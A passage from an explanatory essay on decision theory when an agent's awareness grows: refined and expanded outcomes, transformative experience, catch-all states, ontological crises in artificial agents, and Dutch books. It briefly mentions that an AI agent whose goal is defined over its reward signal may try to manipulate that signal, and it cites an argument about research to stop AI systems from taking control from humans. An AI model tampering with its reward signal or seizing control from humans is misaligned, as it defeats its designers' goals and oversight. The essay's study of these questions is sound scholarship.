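| Finer description | 10, with no thought of crowds | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 |
| Changed beliefs | 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 |
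| Changed basic values | 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 |

In the second row, he had always considered crowds and then heard about a festival. In the third, he has lost much of his taste for the sea. He chooses the mountains in all three cases, so an observer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

A change in his beliefs would show up in the bets he accepts. If he had already considered crowds, he would have paid up to $0.20 for a bet that returns $1 if the coast is crowded, and after hearing about the festival he would pay up to $0.50. Gambles with stated odds can be used to detect a change in his values. If his values are the same, he will still find a two-in-three chance of a quiet week on the coast as good as the mountains. If the value of a quiet week has fallen to 8, only a certain quiet week will be as good as the mountains.

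A finer description is harder to detect, because asking him about crowds beforehand would have made him think of them. An observer could look at the reasons he gave at the time, or mention crowds to half of a group of similar travelers and compare the two halves. But some travelers may take the mention of crowds as a hint that the coast is crowded, which would weaken the comparison. If the agent is a computer program, the observer could test a copy.

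It is hard to tell whether an agent's basic values have changed or it has only noticed something new about an outcome. Suppose someone's choices between gambles show that his utility for a quiet week by the sea has fallen from 12 to 8. He may care less about the sea, or he may have thought of jellyfish. We can rule out jellyfish by specifying a week without them, but then he might think of something else. To know that his values had changed, we would need a description of the outcome that covers everything he cares about, and an agent that is still making discoveries can't be sure it has one.

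### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul has made the best-known case that some changes of this kind prevent rational planning. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about. Gaining sight after a life of blindness is epistemically transformative, and becoming a parent is both. Sebo and Paul (2021) argue in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that because we cannot fully anticipate such changes, they limit our ability to make informed and rational plans, as individuals and as groups.

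Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, interpret epistemic transformation as awareness growth. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness that still allows her to function reasonably well, which is an expansion, or realize that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys other people's company, which is a refinement. Steele and Stefánsson argue largely by elimination. Not knowing which of several experiences one will have is an everyday predicament. Being unable to assign them exact probabilities is a more radical uncertainty, but they doubt that it is extraordinary enough for Paul's examples. Not knowing what the possible experiences are fits those examples much better.

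They deny that this makes rational choice impossible. A prospective parent can ask how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would value parenthood. If she can't tell, she should use the average:

V(parenthood) = Σ P(V⁺) × V⁺(parenthood)

where each V⁺ is a set of values she might have after her awareness has grown. Suppose she gives 0.6 to valuing parenthood at 90 and 0.4 to valuing it at 20. It is then worth 62, and she should choose it over a childless life worth 60. The formula requires that only her awareness changes, that she doesn't expect this to alter her probabilities for the events she has in mind, and that she neither wants nor dreads having any of the possible sets of values.

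One could object that she has no basis for the 0.6. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she can observe people like her who already have children, and can recall how her earlier choices to try something unfamiliar turned out. They suggest someone might learn from experience that the surprises in a career change are moderately good or moderately bad, and use this in the next such decision. This answer seems sensible for epistemic transformation, where there is some evidence, though it may be poor.

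Their treatment of personal transformation is weaker. They recommend that an agent defer only to future selves who are more enlightened and ignore those who have merely become different people. Suppose nearly all parents report being glad they had children. Before she can apply the formula, the agent must decide whether those parents have discovered something valuable or whether parenthood has given them new values that favor it.

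*The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* describes two proposals by Pettigrew, which also treat epistemic and personal transformation separately. For epistemic transformation, he includes the agent's uncertainty about her own utilities in the states, which leads to a calculation like the one above. For personal transformation, he takes a weighted average of the utilities of her different selves, but expected utility theory doesn't determine the weights. If her present self values parenthood at 40 and her future self would value it at 90, equal weights make it worth 65, and she should become a parent. If her present self gets more than 60% of the weight, she should stay childless.

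### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

Paul's parent can at least describe her old life in her new terms, but an artificial agent that replaces its whole model of the world may be unable to do so. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls such a model an ontology and imagines an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on the movement of atoms. When it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer evaluate any state of the world.

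Defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, could avoid the crisis. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world itself. An input such as a reward signal is only a stand-in for the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

His own method is to translate each new state back into the old model. The translation, φ, gives a probability for every old state, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities:

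U_new(*t*) = Σ φ(*s* | *t*) × U_old(*s*)

To find φ, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the answer back, we should get the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same observations. A program adjusts both translations to minimize the total mismatch.

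De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four places. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best of ten runs matched the two new ends with the two old ends and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old interior places. For comparison, the last column adds an invented goal in which the four old places are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

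| New place | Matching old place | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility under the invented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still goes to the right end, which is surely what its designer wanted.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and for agents whose sensors and possible movements stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also uses only the structure of the models and ignores the labels on states, so it is unreliable for an agent that values an original painting over a perfect copy if the two behave alike in every way the model describes.

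More generally, the averaging prevents a new state from being valued above the best old state or below the worst. The tenant's old outcomes ranged from 30 to 90, so the method could not have valued homelessness below 30. If the holidaymaker matched both a quiet and a crowded coast with his old "coast", both would be worth 10, and he would go there even if he knew it was crowded. The method suits a designer who wants to preserve a goal exactly as written, but it is a poor model of an agent that learns what it cares about by noticing new distinctions.

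Some concepts do carry over safely. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, where each model has hidden variables that fully explain how the parts are related. A concept in the first model is guaranteed to be definable from the second model's variables exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Given the concept, the two parts are independent.
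- Either part on its own is enough to determine the concept.

Their example is temperature, which approximately meets both conditions. Two separated portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either one. Once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

The proof starts from the fact that if the second model explains how the portions are related, its variables must contain all the information the portions share, including the temperature. Conversely, the second model might use the complete state of one portion as its hidden variable, so its variables are guaranteed to contain a concept only if we can recover that concept from each portion alone. A similar result holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

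De Blanc's heating agent could therefore keep its goal if its old model had predicted the gas correctly. The result is less helpful when the old model predicted badly, and bad predictions are often why an agent replaces its model. Wentworth and Lorell also note that concepts meeting both conditions don't always exist. The theorem can show that the concept of temperature carries over to the new model, but not how much the agent should care about a distinction its old model lacked.

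Another approach is to leave the goal open while the model develops. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an AI agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent keeps a description of the game's objects alongside a list of candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses about them, and it can revise both. It has no fixed utility function to translate. This works because the game has a goal that the agent can discover, whereas a person deciding whether to have children has no external answer to find.

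### New actions

A new action with familiar outcomes can be valued using existing utilities. Suppose the tenant's brother offers her a room. She thinks there is a 0.7 probability that she would be as well off there as at her old rent, and that otherwise she would be as badly off as at the higher rent. Moving in has an expected utility of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72, compared with 66 for renting and 60 for buying. She prefers moving in to both, but still prefers renting to buying, as Karni and Vierø's theorem for new actions requires.

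Sometimes the offer is evidence. Suppose she has thought of a sale and gives it a probability of 0.05, so that renting is worth 62.7 and buying 60. The landlord then offers her money to move out early. She would never accept, but she thinks a landlord who plans to sell would make this offer with probability 0.6 and any other landlord with probability 0.1. The probability of a sale rises to

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

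The value of renting falls to about 50, so she should buy. Learning that a third option is available has reasonably reversed her ranking of the other two, even though she rejects it. An option's availability is evidence about the state whenever the option is more likely to be available in some states than in others.

A new action can also change the outcomes of the old ones. Her brother may be hurt if she turns him down and keeps paying rent to a stranger, but not if she buys a place of her own. "Renting" has become "renting after refusing my brother". If this lowers the value of renting by 10, it drops from 66 to 56, below buying. The ranking changes because outcomes are described more finely, as in the crowded coast example.

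A new option can also change someone's probabilities merely by describing events differently, which is harder to justify. Karni and Vierø contrast their theory with a model by the economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin, in which dividing an event can change its total probability. As an invented example, suppose a traveler gives illness a probability of 0.1 and declines a policy that costs $12 and pays $100 if she falls ill. An insurer then offers a second policy that covers only infections. This prompts her to consider infections and injuries separately, and she gives them probabilities of 0.08 and 0.06. The original policy now seems worth $14, so she buys it. Under Karni and Vierø's rule for new actions, the two probabilities must add up to the old 0.1, so the policy is still worth $10 and she should keep declining it. The rule is right if she learned nothing about the risk from the second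 policy and had considered the risk properly before. But if thinking about injuries made her notice a danger she had overlooked, 0.14 may be the better estimate.

Steele and Stefánsson leave it open whether newly discovered options raise special puzzles, since an option is something the agent can bring about by choosing it. The examples here need no special theory, because the agent can check whether the new option is evidence about the states, whether it changes the outcomes of the old actions, and whether it has exposed a mistake. If none of these is true, the agent should keep its old ranking.

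### What "the agent's utility function" can mean

At any one time, "the agent's utility function" can have its usual meaning, a function over the outcomes the agent is then aware of. A run of discoveries produces a series of such functions. If the agent's basic values stay the same, consecutive functions agree, up to the choice of zero and unit, on the outcomes that the discovery between them left intact, but they need not agree on anything else.

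The series of utilities may not come from a single function over the finest outcomes the agent will ever distinguish, with the earlier utilities as averages of the later ones. The holidaymaker's 10 for the coast is the average of 12 and 2 only if he had tacitly given a quiet week a probability of 0.8. But when he first considered the question, he gave it 0.5, and he had received no evidence in between. If he had originally valued the coast at 13, no probability would produce that number from 12 and 2.

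The agent's utility function could also mean the one it would have if it were fully aware. This may be closest to what people mean by someone's true interests, and Steele and Stefánsson's advice to defer to a more aware self is similar. But this definition depends on which changes count as enlightenment, and it doesn't describe how the agent chooses before it becomes fully aware.

That leaves the series as a way to predict behavior. Someone who knew the holidaymaker's utilities on Monday could predict that he would choose the coast, but that prediction would be wrong on Tuesday if he thought of the crowds overnight.

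## Choosing when unknown possibilities are suspected

Economists call it awareness of unawareness when an agent suspects that it has overlooked something. The holidaymaker had no such suspicion, so he could not prepare for the thought of crowds. But someone who goes to a film festival may hope to discover a genre she has never heard of, and a government considering an untried technology may fear effects that nobody has imagined. Even though these agents can't describe what they are missing, their suspicion can affect which action is best.

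### The catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed to counter climate change, and most of its side effects are unknown. A policymaker might expect some kind of trouble without being able to say what.

Steele and Stefánsson represent her suspicion by adding a catch-all column to her table. In this invented example, action *f* is to go ahead and *g* is to refrain.

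| | Known cases | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| *f* (go ahead) | 10 | −20 |
| *g* (refrain) | 6 | 6 |

If the catch-all has probability *p*, then

EU(*f*) = 10 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* = 10 − 30*p*

At a probability of 0.2, *f* is worth 4, so she should choose *g*, even though she would choose *f* in every case she can describe. She should switch from *f* to *g* once the probability exceeds 4/30, or about 0.13. Her caution is consistent with maximizing expected utility.

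Steele and Stefánsson's catch-all is subjective and covers only what the agent suspects she has missed. If it contained every possibility missing from her list, then to make sense of it she would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including those she can't articulate. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone has such a grasp.

The obvious objection is that such a catch-all stands only for what the agent already half suspects. If the policymaker has in mind "some unforeseen effect on the weather", she has made no allowance for a war over who controls the particles. Steele and Stefánsson largely accept this. They say that, in a sense, nobody can anticipate an expansion, because any discovery the agent anticipates will only refine its catch-all.

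A catch-all can't protect an agent from every surprise, but it can still be useful. People often reason with vague possibilities. For example, a commuter choosing between her bike and her car can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. She leaves out the details because they don't matter to her choice, whereas the policymaker doesn't know them.

### Inferring an agent's view of the unknown

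An observer can learn something about the policymaker's view of the catch-all from her choices. Let *d* be the value of *f* minus the value of *g* in the catch-all, which is −26 in the table. Overall, *f* is better than *g* by

4 × (1 − *p*) + *d* × *p*

If she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2 and still refuses *f*, then *d* must be below −16. If she gives it 0.5, *d* need only be below −4. An observer can infer from her refusal that she is pessimistic about the unknown, but can't tell how pessimistic without also knowing *p*.

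The same method works within a single case. Suppose going ahead is worth 2 to her if it causes severe smog, and 5 if it causes severe smog but nothing else unusual. If she thinks there is a three-quarters chance that the smog would come alone, then going ahead must be worth −7 if the smog comes with something she can't specify, because 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (−7) = 2. Steele and Stefánsson point out that the method fails when she expects a discovery to divide every case on her list. She then has no fully described case to compare with the others.

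### Setting the missing numbers

In Karni and Vierø's original model, agents always believed that their lists of possibilities were complete. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014) adds an outcome called "none of the above". With two actions and two known outcomes, there are then nine states, and the agent can fully describe only four of them.

The probability an agent assigns to unknown outcomes can be inferred from its bets with familiar prizes. If it will pay up to $0.20 for a bet that returns $1 if an unknown outcome occurs, it assigns that event a probability of 0.2. To find the utility of unknown outcomes, Karni and Vierø add actions that yield whatever the agent discovers if such an outcome occurs. This utility is low if the agent fears the unknown and high if the unknown excites it.

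Their agent satisfies the usual expected-utility axioms, and a discovery doesn't change the ratios between its old probabilities. But the probability the agent assigns to what is still unknown may fall or rise. Exploring the earth left fewer regions to discover, while relativity and the structure of DNA raised new questions. The table shows invented probabilities for each kind of discovery.

| | Old cases | New cases | Still unknown |
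|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | – | 0.20 |
| After a discovery that fills a gap | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| After a discovery that raises new questions | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If the new cases are harmless, so that *f* is worth 10 in them too, then *f* is worth 7.6 overall after the first discovery and 2.5 after the second. A harmless discovery can make the policymaker either bolder or more cautious.

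Theorists disagree somewhat about what the utility of the unknown should depend on. L. A. Paul holds that an agent facing an experience it can't imagine can consider only the value of discovery itself, and Karni and Vierø similarly treat the utility as an attitude to surprises. Steele and Stefánsson answer, as they do for career changes, that experience is a guide. If the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have usually been harmful, an agent has reason to give the catch-all a negative value. They seem right about this case, since enjoying surprises is no reason to expect pleasant ones from the climate.

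Past surprises are also evidence about the probability of the catch-all. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show that in standard logics of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are claims of which he is unaware. They argue that he can still have inductive support for this idea, because he has been surprised before and can see that other people's awareness is limited. Steele and Stefánsson add that an agent should be most open to surprise when its situation is new, or more complex than those in which it has missed something before. (If the agent expects its awareness to grow, a proposed rule called Awareness Reflection also ties its present probabilities to the ones it expects to have later.)

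Schipper's sampling model turns this kind of induction into a formula. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, an observer draws one object at a time and does not know what kinds exist. After *n* draws that have produced *k* kinds, the probability that the next object is of a new kind is

(α*k* + θ) / (*n* + θ)

and the probability that it is of a known kind *j*, which has appeared *n*ⱼ times, is

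(*n*ⱼ − α) / (*n* + θ)

A higher θ makes the observer expect more novelty at the start, and a higher α makes each new kind stronger evidence that more new kinds will appear. When an object of a new kind appears, the counts for the old kinds stay the same and only the denominator changes, so their probabilities keep the same ratios, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

Suppose the policymaker knows of twenty earlier projects she considers similar, which produced five kinds of result among them. The table shows her choice for two values of α, with θ = 1.

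| | Probability of a new kind of result | Value of *f* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1/21, or about 0.05 | about 8.6 | *f* |
| α = 0.5 | 3.5/21, or about 0.17 | 5 | *g* |

The record is the same in both rows, but the choice differs. Schipper shows how to derive α and θ from an agent's choices, but not which values the agent ought to have. When α is 0 and θ is 1, the formula is a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

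The model also assumes that the draws are alike, so that only the number of times each kind appears matters, not the order. This may suit an agency that funds many similar projects, but it is less suitable for solar radiation management, which would be the first project of its kind. The formula gives a first draw a probability of 1 of being novel, because no kinds have been seen yet. To get a more useful answer, the policymaker must decide which earlier technologies count as similar, and the formula does not help with that.

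### When a surprise is worth seeking

An agent may want to be surprised if it would make better choices afterwards. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that hold causal beliefs and revise them when they see something they can't explain. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. People breed cobras for the money, many escape, and the governor learns that his causal model was wrong. In another, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Since the tribe never skips a day, it never learns that the sun would rise anyway.

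To describe an agent that suspects its causal models are incomplete, Halpern and colleagues add two quantities. One is *v*\*, the value the agent expects from learning something unforeseeable. The other is ξ(*a*), the probability that action *a* will lead to such a surprise. The value of the action is then

ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (its value according to the models the agent knows)

Suppose that a sunrise is worth 10 to the tribe, that the ritual costs 1, and that each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. Performing the ritual forever is worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. If the tribe skips one day and its present model is right, it gets 0 that day and then returns to the ritual, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Let *v*\* be 100, and assume that only skipping could lead to a surprise. The tribe should skip if

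ξ × 100 + (1 − ξ) × 81 > 90

which requires ξ to be above 9/19, or about 0.47. If the tribe considers a surprise less likely than that, it will carry on with the ritual. It accepts that it may be missing something, but nothing it does will reveal what.

The main limitation is that *v*\* is the same for every action. The tribe risks one dark day, while a failed attempt to cool the planet could do lasting damage, and an agent that can tell these surprises apart should not value them equally. In other respects the agent is conventional, since it assigns each action a single probability of surprise and chooses the action with the highest expected value.

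### Ranges of probabilities

Often the agent can't settle on a single probability. Suppose the policymaker can say only that the catch-all's probability is between 0.05 and 0.25. Then *f* is worth 8.5 at the low end of that range, which is more than *g*'s 6, but only 2.5 at the high end. Whether she should choose *f* or *g* depends on how she handles the range.

| Rule | Value of *f* | Choice | Axiom it gives up |
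|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one probability, such as 0.1 | 7 | *f* | None |
| Use the worst value in the range | 2.5 | *g* | Independence |
| Prefer an action only if it is better throughout the range | 2.5 to 8.5 | No preference | Completeness |

Under the last rule she has a preferential gap. If *f* improves by 0.5 in both columns, its value ranges from 3 to 9, which still includes 6, so she still has no preference. Whether gaps like this lead to needless losses depends on how she plans.

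The worst-case rule violates Independence, as can be shown with an insurance policy that is worth 0 in the known cases and 30 in the catch-all. The policy's worst value is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, so she prefers a certain 4 to it. She also prefers a certain 4 to *f*, whose worst value is 2.5. By Independence, she should then prefer a certain 4 to a coin flip between *f* and the policy. But the coin flip has an expected utility of 5 in both the known cases and the catch-all, so she values it at 5 and prefers it to the certain 4.

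In Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's model, the agent adopts the worst-case rule only after a discovery, so it satisfies Independence until then. It keeps exact relative probabilities for the old states, and only the new states may be ambiguous. This gives a new explanation of why people avoid ambiguous bets, namely that they prefer to bet on possibilities they have known about for longer. But the agent doesn't suspect unknown possibilities before the discovery, so the model doesn't cover the policymaker's decision.

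*A Model of Limited Foresight* (Kochov 2009) describes an agent who is cautious in advance about what he cannot foresee. In a simplified version of its example, action R pays $10 in period 2 if the first coin toss lands heads and in period 3 if it lands tails. Action L pays $10 in period 3 if the second toss lands heads and in period 4 if it lands tails. Both actions are certain to pay $10. The agent is indifferent to risk and delay, and he foresees the first toss but not the second. He therefore values R at $10 but may value L at less.

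Suppose that when he can't foresee what a payment depends on, he gives a weight of 0.8 to its value at even odds and 0.2 to its worst value. He then values each of L's payments at 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $0 = $4, so he values L at $8. He has considered the worst case for each payment separately and missed that the payments can't both fail.

Ambiguity alone can't explain this choice, because an agent that foresaw both tosses would know that L pays $10 whatever the probabilities and would have no reason to value it less. The distinction between unforeseen and ambiguous events is also the main contribution of *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov, 2018).

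After the first toss, the agent understands the second and values L at $10. If it had sold L for $9 at the start, it would regret the sale whichever way the coin had landed. The agent violates dynamic consistency, which requires it to prefer one action to another now if it is sure to have that preference later. Kochov keeps this requirement only for actions whose payments depend on events the agent foresees. He also proves that, given two other standard conditions, an agent that is always dynamically consistent must value both L and R at $10, as if it had perfect foresight.

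Kochov weakens Independence too, but keeps Completeness and Transitivity. He assumes that the agent knows all the actions it could take, and remarks that people who don't know all their possible actions may choose in cycles. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, drops that assumption. Suppose the tenant can now sign a contract that specifies what she will do in each case she can describe. She loses nothing by signing if she thinks her list of options is complete, but she will refuse, however detailed the contract is, if she suspects that a better option may turn up. Piermont shows that ordinary uncertainty can't explain such a refusal, so the refusal is evidence that an agent is aware of its unawareness.

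### When the unknown outweighs the known

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that the problem is much worse for people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. He restates the argument in *Cluelessness*. It has three main steps:

- To justify preferring one action to another on these grounds, we need reason to expect that it has better consequences overall, including those we can't foresee.
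- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we should not rely on a best guess about which action is better.
- Our understanding of the distant consequences of our actions is too coarse.

He concludes that we should suspend judgment about which action does more good, which leaves a preferential gap between them.

The formula for comparing *f* and *g* shows why DiGiovanni exempts everyday choices, such as how to treat a headache. Suppose one remedy is better by 4 in the known cases, the catch-all has a probability of at most 0.02, and the remedies differ by at most 10 in the catch-all. The first remedy is then better overall by at least 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 10 = 3.72. If the catch-all has a probability of 0.5, the difference could be anything from −3 to 7. For effects on the whole future, DiGiovanni thinks the unknown part is large and that we have no good way to bound its value.

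His own example is work to stop AI systems from taking control away from humans. Research on controlling AI could speed up its development or make companies complacent. Although success sounds clearly good, it is hard to say how a future shaped by humans would compare with one shaped by AI systems. He argues that the balance of these effects depends on arbitrary choices of numbers.

He says coherence theorems don't help here. Even if an agent must act as though it maximizes the expectation of some utility function, this doesn't show that it should use its moral values to assign a number to each vague possibility and then add up the results. This is a good point, because an agent could be coherent with *p* at 0.05 or 0.25, and coherence alone gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

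The second step is the most contentious. Someone can admit that no exact number is justified and still think that one action is probably better. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. In the example with limits of plus and minus 10, the ranking becomes unsettled when *p* passes 4/14, or about 0.29, but those limits are guesses, and different ones would move the threshold. DiGiovanni recognizes some version of this problem, but holds that our understanding is too coarse for impartial altruism wherever the line falls. The essay replies that someone could be justified in acting for the impartial good in at least some contrived situations. A vague boundary can still have clear cases on both sides, so the objection counts mainly against the claim that we are always clueless.

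*A case for ignoring unawareness* considers the pragmatic response that, if DiGiovanni is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another, so we may as well assume he is wrong and follow our best guess. DiGiovanni answers that we can have other reasons for acting, such as avoiding dishonesty or showing compassion. We can use those reasons to choose between two actions that impartial altruism can't rank, and following a best guess may mean acting against them. The pragmatic response therefore works only when the other reasons favor neither action or agree with the guess.

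*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that the challenge is serious but rejects DiGiovanni's standard. It argues that assessing actions by expected global welfare makes a difficult task harder, and that we should begin with the reasons for and against particular actions. This is sensible advice for a person with promises to keep and people to look after. But the paper doesn't show how to rank actions by the impartial standard it replaces, so it can't help an agent whose only aim is to increase total welfare.

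## Checking for guaranteed losses when awareness grows

A discovery can leave an agent certain to lose money, even if it revises its probabilities exactly as reverse Bayesianism requires. Before the tenant thinks of a sale, she is certain that her rent will rise, stay the same or fall. A bookmaker sells her, for $1, a bet that returns $1 if any of these happens. Then he mentions that the owner might sell the apartment. She gives a sale a probability of 0.2 and keeps the old ratio between a rise and no rise. The bet is now worth $0.80 to her, so she accepts his offer to buy it back at that price. She has lost $0.20, whatever happens to the apartment.

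This loss does not depend on the ratio, since she would lose $0.20 however she divided the remaining 0.8. She would lose something if she gave a sale any probability above zero. Ignoring the discovery would not help, because she would then hold a bet that returns nothing if the owner sells.

Pettigrew describes a similar risk in the example of Jan's politics. If you are sure that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and think the three equally likely, you will pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3, one on each position. Together, the bets can only break even, if Jan holds one of those positions, or lose £3, if Jan is a leftist. Pettigrew thinks that seeing this should prompt you to change your probabilities once you have heard of leftists. The tenant did change hers, but she lost $0.20 because she had already bought the bet.

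### The more-aware bookmaker

Whether the loss shows a defect in the tenant depends on what the bookmaker had to know. He had to have thought of a sale when the tenant hadn't, but he didn't have to know whether the owner would sell.

Philosophers usually don't let the bookmaker exploit knowledge the agent lacks. *Money-Pump Arguments* counts only cases in which the agent knew in advance what decision problem it faced, and *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* holds that losing to someone with more information is no sign of irrationality. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) adds that the agent must be in a position to foresee the loss. If a bookmaker profits by solving problems that are too hard for the agent to compute, or because a surgeon secretly alters the agent's brain, that doesn't show that the agent was incoherent.

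An agent can sometimes face a guaranteed loss even when she knows the bookmaker's plan. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) contrasts such a case with an older one by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday. In Hitchcock's case, she pays 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on heads. On waking, she gives tails a probability of 2/3, as many philosophers recommend, and pays 20 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. If the bookmaker sells her the second bet only once, she loses 5 however the coin lands. If he sold it at every waking, she would gain 5 on tails, so he has to know that it is Monday, which she doesn't. The paper's own Dutch book requires no such knowledge,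 and Beauty loses even if she understands the scheme.

This suggests testing whether the agent still loses after being told the plan. The tenant passes this test because she would pay only $0.80 for the bet once she heard about the sale, which the bookmaker would have to mention to explain the plan.

Blaming her is also difficult for a technical reason. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) follows the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in noting that Dutch books with bets at different times assume that the agent has announced how it will revise its probabilities. The tenant could not have announced a probability for a sale before she had thought of a sale. She could have promised to follow reverse Bayesianism, but that rule doesn't determine the probability of a new possibility.

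Someone who wants to predict how AI systems will behave may not care whether a loss is the agent's fault. An agent that keeps losing to more aware opponents will have less money, and its developers may want to fix it. But the tenant already maximized expected utility before and after the discovery, so making her more coherent would not have saved the $0.20. She could have saved it by thinking of a sale earlier, or by suspecting that her list was incomplete. If she had given a probability of 0.2 to a catch-all for possibilities not on her list, she would have paid only $0.80.

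### One loss or an endless series

An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money in the same way every day. The tenant can't be exploited in the same way again because she now knows about sales, so the bookmaker needs a possibility she hasn't yet considered for each new loss.

This limits how often she loses but not how much. As *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes, a bookmaker can increase a guaranteed loss as much as he likes by multiplying every stake by the same number. If the tenant had paid $1 million for a bet that returned $1 million, the bookmaker's remark would have cost her $200,000.

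Suppose she buys a new $1 bet on her complete list after every discovery. If each new possibility gets a probability of 0.2, ten discoveries cost her $2. If each gets half the probability of the one before, starting at 0.2, her total losses never exceed $0.40. After several discoveries, though, she has good evidence that her lists tend to be incomplete, and she would be foolish to pay the full price again.

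*Logical Induction* (2016) treats a related problem in a similar way. A bookmaker can run a Dutch book against any reasoner that lacks a logical fact the bookmaker knows, so only a reasoner that knew all of logic could avoid every Dutch book. The paper adopts a weaker standard, under which no efficiently computable betting strategy may make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that meets this standard can still lose money while it learns. A similar standard seems appropriate for growing awareness, since no agent can allow for every possibility in advance, though an agent that could foresee its losses would still fail it.

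### Four bets against an agent that expects to change its mind

An agent can sometimes predict how a discovery will affect its probabilities without knowing what it will discover. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that her patient has flu. She knows from experience that her confidence in such a diagnosis usually falls to about 70% when she goes through a longer list of diseases, so it seems she should already be less than 90% sure.

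Steele and Stefánsson turn this thought into a rule called Awareness Reflection. Let M be the claim that the agent will become more aware, with nothing else about its knowledge or reasoning changing, and will then give some familiar claim A the probability *r*. The rule requires that

P(A | M) = *r*

If the agent considers several such futures, M₁, M₂ and so on, and is certain that one of them will happen, it follows that

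P(A) = Σ P(Mᵢ) × *r*ᵢ

so its present probability equals the one it expects to have. The informal argument is that the agent should defer to someone who is exactly like it but more aware. The formal argument is a Dutch book, adapted from one that van Fraassen gave in 1984 for a more general rule called Reflection.

Suppose an agent gives M a probability of 0.5 and gives A a probability of 0.6 on the assumption that M is true. But if M is true, it will by definition give A only 0.4. The bookmaker sells it three bets now:

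- Bet 1 returns 1 if A and M are both true. Its fair price is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
- Bet 2 returns 0.6 if M is false. Its fair price is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
- Bet 3 returns 0.2 if M is true. Its fair price is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

If M turns out to be true, the agent also sells him Bet 4, which pays him 1 if A is true. The agent now gives A a probability of 0.4, so it accepts 0.4 for this bet.

| | M false | M and A true | M true, A false |
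|---|---|---|---|
| Price of Bets 1 to 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Return on Bet 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Return on Bet 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Return on Bet 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Received for Bet 4 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paid out on Bet 4 | – | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** |

Bets 1 and 2 together amount to a bet on A that costs 0.6, with a refund if M is false. If M is true, the agent in effect sells this bet back for 0.4 and loses 0.2. With Bet 3 added, the agent loses 0.1 in every case instead of 0.2 only when M is true. In general, the loss is P(M) × (P(A | M) − *r*). If P(A | M) is below *r* instead of above it, the bookmaker reverses the bets.

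Unlike the tenant, this agent loses even if the bookmaker explains his plan. The bookmaker uses only the agent's own forecast of its probabilities, and he doesn't need to know anything about what the agent will discover.

### The conditions on Awareness Reflection

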